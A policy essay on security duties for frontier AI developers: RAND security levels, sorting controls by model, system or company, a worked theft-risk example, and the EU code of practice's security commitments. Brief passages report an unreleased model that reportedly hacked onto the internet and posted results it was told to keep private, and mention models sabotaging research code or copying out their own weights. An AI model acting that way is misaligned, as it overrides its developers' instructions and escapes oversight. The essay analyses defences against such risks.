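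All these requirements apply once a company has a "covered model", meaning one that passes a capability threshold the company chooses. The company must then provide a network, a set of buildings and a personnel program to protect it. Lower-risk models can stay outside the enclaves. The draft is mainly meant for companies that use their models to automate their own research, and the public cannot reach anything on the isolated network. A company that wanted to sell a covered model over the internet would presumably have to keep a copy somewhere less secure.

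NIST (2025) is also preparing overlays for AI systems, including one for developers. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST write voluntary standards extending SL4 and SL5 to integrity, meaning protection against tampering. Nevo, who co-wrote the 2024 RAND study, proposes a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. RAND has since examined the compliance regimes of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries for lessons about AI security. None of these documents is binding on companies, but a regulator who wanted to impose SL3 could now cite numbered controls.

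### Sorting the controls

The catalog *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* doesn't treat a single AI model as a unit. To see how much of the security scale could apply to one model, suppose a regulator told a company to apply a control to that model and let it ignore its other models. If the company could do that, the control belongs to the weight file. If the control would automatically protect every model on the same machines, it belongs to the system that holds the weights. If the company would have to change how it handles staff, suppliers or office computers generally, the control belongs to the whole company.

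This test sorts seventeen controls from RAND's 2024 lists as follows. The second column gives the level at which each control first appears.

| Control | Level | Unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored weights | SL1 | Weight file | Each file can have its own key |
| Logging access to the weights | SL1 | Weight file | The company can keep a separate log for each file |
| Registry of copies | SL2 | Weight file | Each entry records a copy of one model |
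| Approval by several people before anyone handles weights | SL3 | Weight file | The rule can name one file |
| Guards at data centers | SL2 | System | They protect everything in the building |
| Hardened interfaces | SL3 | System | Models usually share the software that runs them |
| Isolated weight storage | SL4 | System | The separation surrounds whatever is inside |
| Hardware limits on output | SL4 | System | The cap applies to the connection, not the file |
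| Confidential computing | SL4 | System | It depends on the chips |
| Identity management and multifactor login | SL1 | Whole company | Staff use one account for all their work |
| Software updates | SL1 | Whole company | An attacker can start from any neglected device |
| Security training | SL1 | Whole company | People carry their habits between projects |
| Incident response | SL1 | Whole company | The team rarely knows at first what an intruder wants |
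| Review of suppliers | SL2 | Whole company | Many teams use the same products |
| Insider threat program, including staff vetting | SL3 | Whole company | A check covers a person, not a project |
| Monitoring for unusual behavior | SL3 | Whole company | Warning signs can appear anywhere |
| Vetting of investors | SL4 | Whole company | They invest in the company |

Four controls apply to the file, five to the system and eight to the company. A different selection would change those numbers, but RAND's headings divide its measures in a similar way. RAND lists 30 of its 106 measures through SL3 under weight security and four under the model's resistance to hostile inputs. The other 72 concern networks, devices, staff, testing, incident response and company policy.

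Thiergart and colleagues likewise wrote all 43 controls in the SL5 draft for covered models as a group or for something wider. Judging by the guidance for each control, about 17 concern the enclaves, their chips or operations on the weights. Seven concern the wider isolated network and its rooms, and five concern screening outside data for hidden attacks. Ten concern suppliers and four concern staff.

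Some of the placements are debatable, such as that of the registry of copies. It is classed as a control on one model because a company could keep an accurate register for that model and none for the rest. But a register that lists only the copies people remembered to report is not much use against theft, so RAND also wants the company to look for unregistered copies, which requires searching the whole network.

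RAND also lists encryption and role-based access among its controls "related to model weights", but both depend on how well the company manages staff records and logins. Role-based access gives each person permissions according to their job. It works only if somebody keeps an accurate list of who has which job and who has left, and if nobody can log in as somebody else. A rule could require encryption for one model, but if the login system is weak, an attacker can log in as an authorized researcher and have the system decrypt the file.

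Data center guards protect a whole building, which another firm often owns. RAND considers the SL2 requirement for guarded data centers met if a company keeps its weights with a standard cloud provider. The developer can then get this control only by contract, and the same guards protect the provider's other customers.

Staff vetting is the hardest control to assign to either one model or the whole company. The five sensitivity levels in the SL5 draft concentrate the strictest checks on the few people who have custody of a model's weights, but vetting only them would miss others who can affect the weights. RAND's definition of a "sensitive interaction" at SL2 includes direct access to the weights, any code that can reach them and any configuration file that affects the system's security. An engineer who maintains the login service, for example, can decide who opens the weight files even if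 he never opens one himself. People in such roles tend to serve every model at once, so the vetting belongs to the company, even if most employees get only a light version of it.

Monitoring is also hard to classify as a control for one model or for the whole company. RAND lists its automated search for anomalies under weight security, and a company can watch one file for unusual access. But NIST's catalog describes an insider threat program as combining technical and nontechnical information, including human resources records, in one place. The catalog cites evidence that conflicts with colleagues and continuing disgruntlement often come before some kinds of insider crime. An alarm on the weight file might detect a theft, but probably too late for the company to act on those earlier signs.

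Counting controls doesn't show which ones matter most, and RAND's experts disagreed about the ranking. They overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of modern, well-built security infrastructure, which belongs to the company and lets a security team control and monitor everything else, and of confidential computing, which belongs to the system. RAND also warned that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so good encryption doesn't compensate for poor screening of new hires. A model with all four file-level controls and nothing else would not reach even SL1.

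### Algorithmic insights have no model to attach to

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, published a second scale, for algorithmic insights. It has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, one for each class of attacker.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Over a year, that is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. A rival who was a year behind and stole all the techniques that produced this gain could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing.

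A weight file belongs to one model from the start, but an insight might first appear in a small experiment, go into this year's model and stay in use for the next three. If the experiment showed that a promising idea fails, the insight may never reach a model, yet it could still save a competitor from repeating the failure. Somebody may also steal an insight before it is in any model that a regulator knows about. A company using the insight scale therefore starts by naming the technique it wants to protect and the attacker it fears, then looks up what that protection would probably require.

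The main principle is compartmentalization, or limiting how many people and places hold the complete insight. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. At ISL3 the company formally classifies its information, divides its network and runs an insider threat program. ISL4 and ISL5 could mean isolated, shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, remote work and communication. A company might need government help to manage some of these measures.

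People are also a bigger security risk for insights than for weights. In 2024, RAND scored amateurs as having little chance of getting closer to the weights through bribery. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants rated human intelligence threats highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, and gave the same rating to weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures. This is probably partly because employees can accidentally reveal an insight in a casual conversation or a conference talk, while a file of several terabytes is hard to give away by accident.

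Weight security still comes first, because a thief who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore tell companies to meet a suitable security level for the weights and then add measures to protect the insights. The two levels can differ. A company that thinks spies are more interested in its weights might hold them at the fourth level and its insights at the second.

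They expect security to conflict more sharply with productivity for insights at the highest levels, because protecting what researchers carry in their heads requires wider restrictions on daily work. A ban on discussing an unpublished training method at a conference, for example, has to stay in force when a researcher moves from one model to the next.

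## Can a condition on one model carry a duty that covers the whole firm?

Some security failures at an AI company do not involve any particular model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan use three of them to argue for regulating the company. In the first, a developer guards a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own. In the second, a developer vets its employees and new hires poorly, and someone sabotages the internal systems it relies on for safety. In the third, a developer secretly abolishes an internal safeguard against such failures, such as a committee that reviews who has access to what. They conclude that rules about how a developer handles its models "will not address any such failure mode".

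In their wider argument, Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker can't usually do anything that makes it more dangerous. A bank keeps providing its financial products, so a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Where theft is concerned, model weights are more like the bank's product, because the danger to the public rises when somebody misconfigures the login server, even though the file hasn't changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that one failure can spread to the rest of a company. For example, a developer might use a model with bad goals to watch for intruders or disloyal staff, and every other model would then depend on its reports.

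The paper came out in July 2025. A year later, Transformer described Ball as OpenAI's recently appointed head of strategic futures, so one of the two authors now works for a company their proposal would regulate.

A law has to settle which companies it covers and what those companies must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base both decisions on the company, but a law could cover a company because of one of its models and then impose duties on the whole business. Whether a condition on one model can create a firm-wide duty depends largely on treating these as separate decisions.

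### Five models behind one login

Suppose a company has five models, A to E, that all depend on one identity system, the service that checks who employees are when they log in. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that an attacker compromises that system and steals all five models. Each model also has a separate 2 percent chance per year of being stolen some other way, perhaps through a badly configured storage server. These separate risks are independent of the identity system and of each other.

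The chance that neither thing happens during the year is 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882, so Model A's total risk is 11.8 percent.

If a regulator now makes better security a condition of approving model A, and the company cuts A's own risk from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, A's total risk falls only to 1 − (0.90 × 0.995), or about 10.5 percent. Even removing A's own risk completely would leave the total at 10 percent. Halving the risk to the identity system instead would lower the total to 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or about 6.9 percent, for each of the five models.

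| What the company does | Yearly risk to A | Yearly risk to each of B to E | Expected number of models stolen per year | Chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.8% | 11.8% | 0.59 | 18.6% |
| Cuts A's own risk to 0.5% | 10.5% | 11.8% | 0.58 | 17.4% |
| Cuts every model's own risk to 0.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.52 | 12.2% |
| Halves the shared risk | 6.9% | 6.9% | 0.35 | 14.1% |

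The last column complicates the argument for regulating the company. Five separate conditions, one per model, do more to prevent a first theft than halving the shared risk does, because a failure of the identity system counts only once in that column even though the company loses five models. If the five models are so similar that one stolen copy does nearly all the damage, a regulator might reasonably prefer the five conditions. If the models differ, so that each theft gives the thief something new, the shared system matters more.

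The result also depends on the made-up numbers. If the shared risk were 2 percent and each model's own risk 10 percent, cutting A's own risk by three quarters would reduce its total to about 4.5 percent, while halving the shared risk would only reduce it to 10.9 percent. No public estimates of either risk seem to exist for a real company. The 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic went through accounts and office software that many teams use, which suggests the shared risk isn't small, but neither intruder reached any weights.

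### Before the application and after the withdrawal

Most approval schemes focus on release, but a model can be stolen over a much longer period. Suppose a company takes four months to train a model and one month to test it, sells it for a year, and then keeps the weights in storage for two more years. A security condition that applies only while the model is on sale covers 12 of those 41 months.

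A government can make the condition start earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes several new AI institutions, would authorize developers to train potentially risky frontier systems only if they submit to oversight. It suggests that access to the latest AI chips could also depend on taking part. In the example, starting before training would add the five months of training and testing, for a total of 17 months. The scheme would also look much more like a firm license, because the government would decide whether a developer may train at all.

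An early start is harder to arrange if a dangerous capability triggers the condition. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's capabilities are hardest to establish during training, and may remain uncertain until training ends or even afterward. A company in its third month of training therefore might not know whether the strict rules applied to the checkpoints it was saving.

Once a company withdraws a model, it no longer needs permission to sell it, so a condition on selling it lapses even though the company still has the weights. A well-funded state may not want a two-year-old model, since it could probably train something better, but a criminal group that can't train its own might still find it useful.

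Former employees can also leak what they know. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on algorithmic insights thought even amateur attackers could feasibly obtain insights through former employees. Their second security level for insights includes structured exit procedures for departing staff. An engineer who resigns six months after model A's withdrawal may remember how the company trained it, but by then A has no approval that could require an exit interview.

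### Secrets and models that nobody submits

A company applies for approval of the models it wants to sell, which leaves out much of what a thief might take, including algorithmic insights that contribute to many models or to none. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. Someone who stole the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. Approval of a single model would not have covered that loss.

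The theft would have helped only someone with enough computing, data and engineering talent to use the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without these could still sell the secret to someone who had them.

Lawmakers could regulate dangerous secrets directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would work, because a law would have to describe in advance which algorithms it covered, and the description might itself reveal something to an adversary. That is a good argument against a list of forbidden techniques, but a weaker one against requiring each company to classify its own secrets and protect the most sensitive ones, which is roughly what the third insight level involves. However, that requirement would be a duty on the company rather than a condition on one model.

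The company may also hold models that it never intends to release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had hacked its way onto the internet and publicly posted its benchmark results to GitHub, although OpenAI had told it to keep them private. According to Transformer, OpenAI appears to have disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. The company took the model down, improved its safeguards and started using it internally again. It had no legal obligation to do any of this, and a condition on selling the model would not have applied.

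Unreleased models are attractive to insiders as well. Transformer describes how a malicious employee could hijack a well-behaved AI and have it hand its own weights to a foreign government, or strip out a model's safety filters and use it for a large cyberattack. The employee would need access to the model, but the company would not need to have released it.

Other models go unreviewed because they are too small. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models at coding and math. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They also doubt that dozens or hundreds of such small models working in parallel are necessarily safer than one large model.

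In their most interesting case for security, a company has a very capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model trained on some of that knowledge. An authority examining the models one at a time could reasonably approve both with light security. But a thief who got into the company's shared storage would get both and could combine them.

### What a recall recovers

When a developer breaks the rules for a model, the regulator can take that model off the market. In the EU, the European Commission's power to order recalls of general-purpose AI models was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall is a sensible remedy for many kinds of violation. If a model gives dangerous advice, for example, a recall stops the company from providing that model.

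Recalling a model after its weights are stolen takes it away from the company's paying customers, but the thief can go on using the stolen copy. The threat of a recall is more useful before a theft, because a company that would lose its revenue from model A in a recall has a good reason to protect A.

In the five-model example, suppose an attacker breaks into the identity system and steals all five models. If only model A's approval came with a security condition, the regulator can withdraw A, but that does nothing about the theft of B to E or the weakness in the identity system, which will also guard the next model. The company might repair the system anyway, out of embarrassment or because its customers insist.

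Revoking a firm license wouldn't bring the weights back either. But a regulator with power over the company's whole business could forbid it to train or store another powerful model until it had fixed the identity system, even if the company had no model on sale. However, revoking the license of a company with hundreds of millions of users is so drastic that regulators might rarely do it, and companies would know this. A firm-wide regime probably needs smaller penalties as well.

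### Rewording the condition

A condition on one model can carry a firm-wide duty if the regulator writes it broadly enough. For example, a regulator could allow a developer to sell model A only while the developer screens everyone who can change its login systems, secures every set of weights it stores, released or not, and classifies and protects its algorithmic secrets. The problems above arise only when a condition covers just the model it is attached to.

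The EU code of practice already does this in part. The rules concern models on the European market, but the security measures listed in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) include protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insider threats.

Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for this too. They describe a statute that would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, or with at least $100 million worth of computing, and would regulate that developer's risky activities in general. They say this could be a sensible intermediate step. Their claim that some failures are out of reach is therefore about requirements that deal only with models, and it leaves open whether a model can be the reason a requirement applies.

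An agency can usually impose only the conditions its statute allows, and a company could argue that screening its payroll staff has nothing to do with model A. Lawmakers can avoid most of that dispute by stating in the statute that conditions may cover the developer's whole organization.

A broad enough condition on one model requires the same security as a license for the whole firm would. The two still differ in who has the duty, when it starts and when it ends.

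A company that never needs an approval never has the duty. This could be a new lab with valuable techniques but no finished model, or a company that keeps its models just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how much is open to argument when the threshold is based on training compute. If a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, for example, it isn't obvious whether to count the repeated computing twice. Nor is it clear whether to include the computing that generated artificial training data. A company near the threshold has an incentive to pick whichever answers keep it below.

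Spending is easier to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording sets a threshold of $1 billion a year, which an auditor could check mostly from the company's accounts. A company could try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

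However, a spending threshold can miss a small company with a cheap and dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and admit they have no very good answer to serious risks from systems behind the frontier. A model-based trigger could catch such a company. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside assessment of AI companies, cites the computing used in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, as a proxy that went wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also considers thresholds based on a model's performance, such as how well it finds software vulnerabilities, and on its impact, such as how many commercial users it has. A law can apply when any one of several thresholds is met, but it would then cover more companies.

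A condition normally takes effect when a developer first needs the permission it is attached to. A firm license takes effect when the activity starts, and the sample wording would cover a company that only "plans to spend" more than $1 billion in the current year. A new, well-funded lab would then have to vet its first researchers. A condition on its first model would require this only if it took effect very early.

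Careful drafting helps most in setting when the duty ends. If only model A carries the broad condition, the company can withdraw A and then legally let its staff screening lapse, although it still has the other four models. If all five carry the condition, withdrawing one has little effect on the duty. A leading developer that releases a new model every few months might always have at least one approval in force, and the condition would then work almost like a license.

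Putting the duty in a model's license would be clumsy, though. If the regulator rewrote its conditions every year, the company could have five versions of the same screening duty, and it would probably follow the strictest. The company and the regulator would also argue about what counts as a new model. Developers create models by fine-tuning, combining and adding software to existing ones, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would make little sense to require extensive disclosures after every minor tweak. If the duty applied to the firm directly, staff screening would continue whether or not an update produced a new model.

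The intermediate statute they describe avoids the lapsing problem because it covers any developer that "has trained" a qualifying model, which a company can't undo by taking the model off the market.

### The most capable model in the building

Lawmakers still have a good reason to refer to models, because the harm a thief can do depends on what the stolen model is capable of. The protection a company needs therefore depends largely on its most capable model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security. Regulators have used training compute as a stand-in for capability. For example, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

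A company's spending is a poor guide to how much harm its models could do if stolen. One company might spend $2 billion on models that would be of little use to a criminal, while another spends $200 million on a model that is very good at designing pathogens. The $1 billion threshold would cover only the first company.

A rule could combine the two approaches by requiring the company to meet the highest security level that any model it holds needs. Suppose model A needs SL4, which should stop most operations by leading state agencies, and models B to E need only SL2. The company's identity system would then have to meet SL4, because somebody who breaks into it can reach A. The same would apply to any other company system that gives access to A.

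A firm-wide duty based on the most dangerous model a company holds would have to count unreleased models, research variants and retired files. The required security level would then fall only when the company deleted that model. This would give companies a reason to delete old weights, which they don't have under a condition that ends when sales end.

Secrets would also need to count, because a company with only modest models could still have a training method that a foreign state badly wants.

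In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan come close to accepting a capability trigger. They say it might be reasonable to impose requirements on any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities or tendencies, but they urge caution because experts disagree about what would count as evidence. They also worry about incentives, since a developer is better off not looking for a dangerous capability if finding one brings expensive security duties. Less testing would be a serious loss, because much of what the public knows about these models currently comes from developers' own tests. A law could require regular testing, or let outsiders do it, but a developer that did not want to find anything could still make the tests easy.

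Cost is another difficulty, because under the highest-level rule one very dangerous model could force SL4 controls on systems throughout the company. Most companies would then try to separate the dangerous model from everything else.

### Moving one model behind a wall

The strongest objection to a firm-wide duty is that a company can separate one model from the rest of the firm. Suppose it moves model A's weights into an enclave with its own building, machines, login system, administrators and encryption keys. Its staff work on nothing else, and nothing on the office network can connect to the enclave. An attacker who breaks into the company's main identity system gets the weights of models B to E but not A's.

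If the company has really done all this, a regulator can again examine and regulate the security of A on its own. An inspector can visit one building, and the condition on A can cover the enclave and leave out the rest of the company, where thousands of employees keep their ordinary laptops and open chat channels. Strict vetting for the marketing department would be hard to justify when nobody there can access the weights. US defense contractors already use enclaves to limit how much of their business has to meet certain government security rules.

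Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide some support for this with a series of scenarios about an invented company. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the composition of the data affects a secret training recipe that belongs to another team. At the first insight level, she can open the other team's repository and read the whole recipe, and so could an attacker who had stolen any one employee's login. At the fourth level, each team's secrets have separate encryption keys and key management systems. An attacker who controlled every server in Dr. Chen's compartment would learn nothing about the recipe beyond the summary her team received. At the fifth level, the teams also have separate buildings, staff and suppliers, so a spy agency would need a separate operation against each.

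If a company can do this for secrets, it can presumably do it for a file of weights, which no one ever needs to discuss.

In the five-model example, if the enclave cuts A off completely from the shared risk, A's total risk falls from 11.8 percent to 2 percent, compared with 6.9 percent if the shared risk is halved. If one in five compromises of the main identity system still leads into the enclave, perhaps because some administrators work on both sides, A's risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or about 4 percent. The enclave lowers A's risk more than halving the shared risk does, as long as it stops more than half of those compromises.

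The other four models stay at 11.8 percent. If all five were equally valuable to a thief, halving the shared risk would still prevent more harm. A perfect enclave would prevent more only if A were worth more than four times as much as each of the others. Some companies may well be in that position, with one new model that has dangerous abilities and several older ones that don't.

The first weakness in the objection is recruitment. Many of the enclave's staff will probably have worked elsewhere in the company first, so a foreign agency could get someone hired into an ordinary team and wait for a transfer. The company can screen people again when they enter the enclave, but it will know less about them if it took no notice of them during their earlier years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that detecting a planted employee remains difficult. They think compartments would limit such a person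 to one area of secrets, but that offers little protection if the area is the enclave.

Administrators are a second problem. An enclave with its own login system can still rely on the main company to report who has been fired, decide which contractors may enter the building and choose which hardware to buy. Senior executives outside the enclave may be able to approve exceptions. At the fourth insight level the company minimizes or eliminates shared resources between compartments, and at the fifth it also uses separate suppliers. These measures reduce the problem, but adopting all of them comes close to running a second company.

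Code has to come in from outside as well. In the SL5 draft, the company tests and signs all code before it runs in the enclave, but engineers can write that code elsewhere. Someone who hides a flaw in it only has to get past the reviewers. AI models now write much of this code. According to Transformer, Anthropic said in June that Claude had written more than 80 percent of its internal code, and a sufficiently capable model could sabotage research code in small ways that are hard to notice. Developers also use a lot of open-source software. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought attacks through software suppliers were highly feasible for every class of attacker.

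Conversation is the hardest to control. Researchers inside and outside the enclave need to know about some of each other's discoveries. At the third insight level, Dr. Chen gets a sanitized summary of the training recipe through a logged channel. At the fifth, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her request goes through an administrator who isn't cleared to see its technical content. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this separation particularly challenging in AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. An internal AI assistant with access to many teams' documents could undo some of the separation by revealing restricted information in an answer.

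The weaknesses involving conversation mostly expose secrets, and bad code mostly allows sabotage, although it could also help to smuggle weights out. None of these weaknesses gives an outsider with a stolen office password an easy way to copy a file of several terabytes. If a condition is meant to prevent outsiders from stealing one model's weights in bulk, a well-built enclave can confine most of the duty to that model. The objection is strongest for a model that the company is not selling, such as a dangerous research variant or a retired model that it wants to keep, because almost nobody needs access to it and it has no customers.

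The objection also succeeds against any proposal to apply the strictest security level to a whole company. Thiergart and colleagues present the SL5 draft as a response to the need for security standards for AI data centers, and applying those standards to subscription sales staff would serve little purpose. A sensible firm-wide duty would probably require heavy controls in the enclave and lighter ones elsewhere, for recruitment, administrators, code and departing staff.

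The objection weakens further when the company finishes its next dangerous model, F. Secure buildings are expensive, so the company will probably put F in the enclave with A. The two models then share a login system, administrators and locks, so a condition on F that requires better locks also protects A.

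## What does the EU code of practice require on security, and of whom?

In the EU, the duty to secure an AI model already extends to much of the company around it. The duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The article applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the European market. They must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 does not define "adequate" or mention staff or office networks.

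The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in the details of the AI Act's requirements. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted it as independent experts appointed by the European Commission, which published it on July 10, 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and the rest have to show it some other way. The chapter states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

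### Which companies it covers

The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's systemic-risk obligations, according to their statement at the start of the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. They were worried about the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, citing estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption that models above it pose systemic risk.

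The Commission lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Many of the smaller ones probably have no model near the frontier, so the security chapter would not apply to them. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, as Tech Policy Press reported, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list. Article 55 still applies to either company if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, but neither has promised any of the code's specific measures.

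### The Security Goal

The security rules are in Commitment 6. Signatories promise to protect "their models and their physical infrastructure" throughout each model's lifecycle, so that the risks from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release stay acceptable. The lifecycle includes development before launch, so the promise as written covers training checkpoints.

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers the company's security must withstand. The goal must take into account the current and expected capabilities of "their models", in the plural. A company would therefore normally set one goal for everything the code covers, and a more capable model still in training should already raise that goal. This comes close to a rule that a company's most dangerous model determines how well the company must protect itself.

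A signatory can't set a security goal that covers only weak attackers. The goal must cover attackers "including" non-state external threats, insider threats and any others the company expects, and Samwald and colleagues define "including" to mean that the list is a minimum. They describe the non-state attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with their own hacking infrastructure but no access to the target at the start. This nearly matches RAND's description of a crime syndicate, the attacker that SL3 is meant to stop. Their definition of insider threats includes senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have got themselves hired, as well as accidental leaks and AI models that copy out their own weights.

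The code's list of threats includes foreign intelligence agencies only if the company expects them to attack. OpenAI has called itself one of the most targeted organizations in the world, so it would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect such attacks.

The third draft of the code, from March 2025, committed signatories to at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent and covered assets associated with the weights, such as algorithmic insights. In the final text, each company sets its own security goal, and RAND's study appears only as an example of guidance that a company can compare its measures with. The detailed measures protect model parameters and include nothing specifically for algorithmic insights, although the Act's recitals mention algorithms among the things a provider could secure.

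The attackers a company must defend against are much the same, so the change probably matters more for checking compliance. Under the draft, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could have compared a company's security with a published benchmark. Now it has to judge the company's argument that its measures meet the goal it set for itself.

Measure 6.2 requires the company to adopt the measures needed to meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. The company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it can phase in its measures as a model's capabilities grow. Phasing them in saves money early in a training run, when the checkpoints aren't worth much. But RAND estimates that a company needs six to twelve months to add the controls for SL3, so one that waits for tests to reveal a dangerous capability will have started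 too late.

### Twenty-five objectives

Appendix 4 has five parts containing 25 objectives, each with at least one method for achieving it.

| Part | Objectives | Main measures | What the wording covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | 4 | Multifactor login, strong passwords, email filtering, rules on removable media, software updates | Accounts, devices and networks generally |
| 4.2 Unreleased parameters | 6 | Registry of copies, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption, confidential computing "as appropriate", restricted entry to data centers | Weights and the places that hold them |
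| 4.3 Interfaces | 4 | Access permissions checked at least every six months, security review of software, limits on output, few people with direct access | Software and people that can reach the weights |
| 4.4 Insider threats | 4 | Background checks, training, sandboxes, checks on training data | Some staff, models and data |
| 4.5 Assurance | 7 | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, integrity tests, intrusion detection, a security team | The company, including "all networks and devices" |

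A model's parameters are still "unreleased" if the company only sells access to it over the internet, so part 4.2 presumably protects commercial models as well as secret ones.

Twelve of the 25 objectives concern model weights, the systems and software that can access them, the models themselves, or their training data. Another twelve do not mention a model: all of those in parts 4.1 and 4.5, plus the training on insider threats. Background checks fall in between because they apply to people but depend on what those people could access. About half of the appendix therefore regulates the company, although the document exists because of particular models.

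The company-wide requirements are quite broad. Part 4.5 calls for tools that detect intruders on every network and device, which would include a salesperson's laptop. Part 4.1 also calls for a "zero trust architecture", in which systems verify each request even when it comes from inside the company's network. This should make it harder to get from employees' ChatGPT accounts to OpenAI's code, as Hacktron did.

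None of the 25 objectives deals specifically with suppliers, though. RAND lists supplier review under SL2, and Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through other firms' products.

A company with an enclave could use the substitution rule to reduce the security duties that apply company-wide. For example, the purpose of intrusion detection in part 4.5 is to notice malicious activity. A developer that kept its covered weights in a separate building with its own network could argue that closely monitoring that building achieves this for the weights, and that monitoring its marketing department adds nothing. It would have to justify the substitution to the AI Office, and whether the Office would accept it is unknown. The code does allow for such an argument, since it lists "organisational context and digital infrastructure" among the reasons for deviating.

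### What the code requires against insiders

The background checks in part 4.4 apply to employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain" access to unreleased parameters or to the systems that manage that access. This covers the engineer who runs the login service as well as the researcher who opens the parameter files. It may also cover a new hire who is likely to transfer to a sensitive team, but probably not most sales staff.

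The stated purpose is to stop hostile people from getting jobs that give access. The code does not specify what a check must cover or require a company to repeat it. A company could screen an engineer once in 2026 and rely on the result for as long as he works there. Under the SL5 draft, companies would rescreen staff every 13 to 18 months.

Signatories must also provide training on recognizing and reporting insider threats. The code does not specify who should take it, but training only the people with access to weights would make little sense, since a colleague on another team may notice something odd.

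Two of the insider measures require companies to run their models in sandboxes, such as virtual machines, so that a model can't copy its own weights out, and to check training data for signs of tampering. An insider could also sabotage a model by changing the training code, but the appendix has no measure aimed directly at that. The nearest are the security reviews in part 4.3, which cover only software with access to the weights.

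The code also limits how many people can reach the weights without going through software that restricts copying. To check whether the insider measures work, part 4.5 requires "periodic personnel integrity testing" but gives no details. A company might, for example, send an employee a fake offer of money for confidential files and see whether the employee reports it.

RAND places both integrity testing and confidential computing at SL4, so in those two respects the code goes beyond the level named in the March draft. But the code does not require the insider threat program that RAND puts at SL3, in which one team can combine computer logs with personnel records, and it has no exit procedures for departing staff. A company could follow the appendix and still hold a background check, a training record and a security alert about the same engineer in three different departments, with no team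 required to combine them.

The code's measures do not cover most of the known insider cases. Linwei Ding took designs and software for Google's AI supercomputers, but the code requires alerts only when parameters are copied. Part 4.2 calls for regular inspections of data centers and "other sensitive working environments" for unauthorized devices, but only to protect systems that hold parameters, so it probably would not have required OpenAI to check the television in its executive conference room.

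### Company facts in a model's report

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. The Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company first sends a shorter interim version. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe the Security Goal, every security measure in place and how these measures meet the goal. If the company has replaced any listed measure, it must explain why the substitute works. Measure 7.4 also requires the company to include any reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows.

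Each Model Report therefore covers one model but also describes the company's login system, background checks and security team. If an outside reviewer found that former contractors could still log in, that finding would belong in the next model's report, even though it applied equally to all the company's other models.

Samwald and colleagues offer two ways to avoid describing the same defenses in every report. A company can refer to information it has already sent to the AI Office, or write a single Model Report for several models if the safeguards for one "cannot be understood without reference to the other model(s)". Five models behind one identity system arguably meet that test, because the security of each depends on how the company protects all of them.

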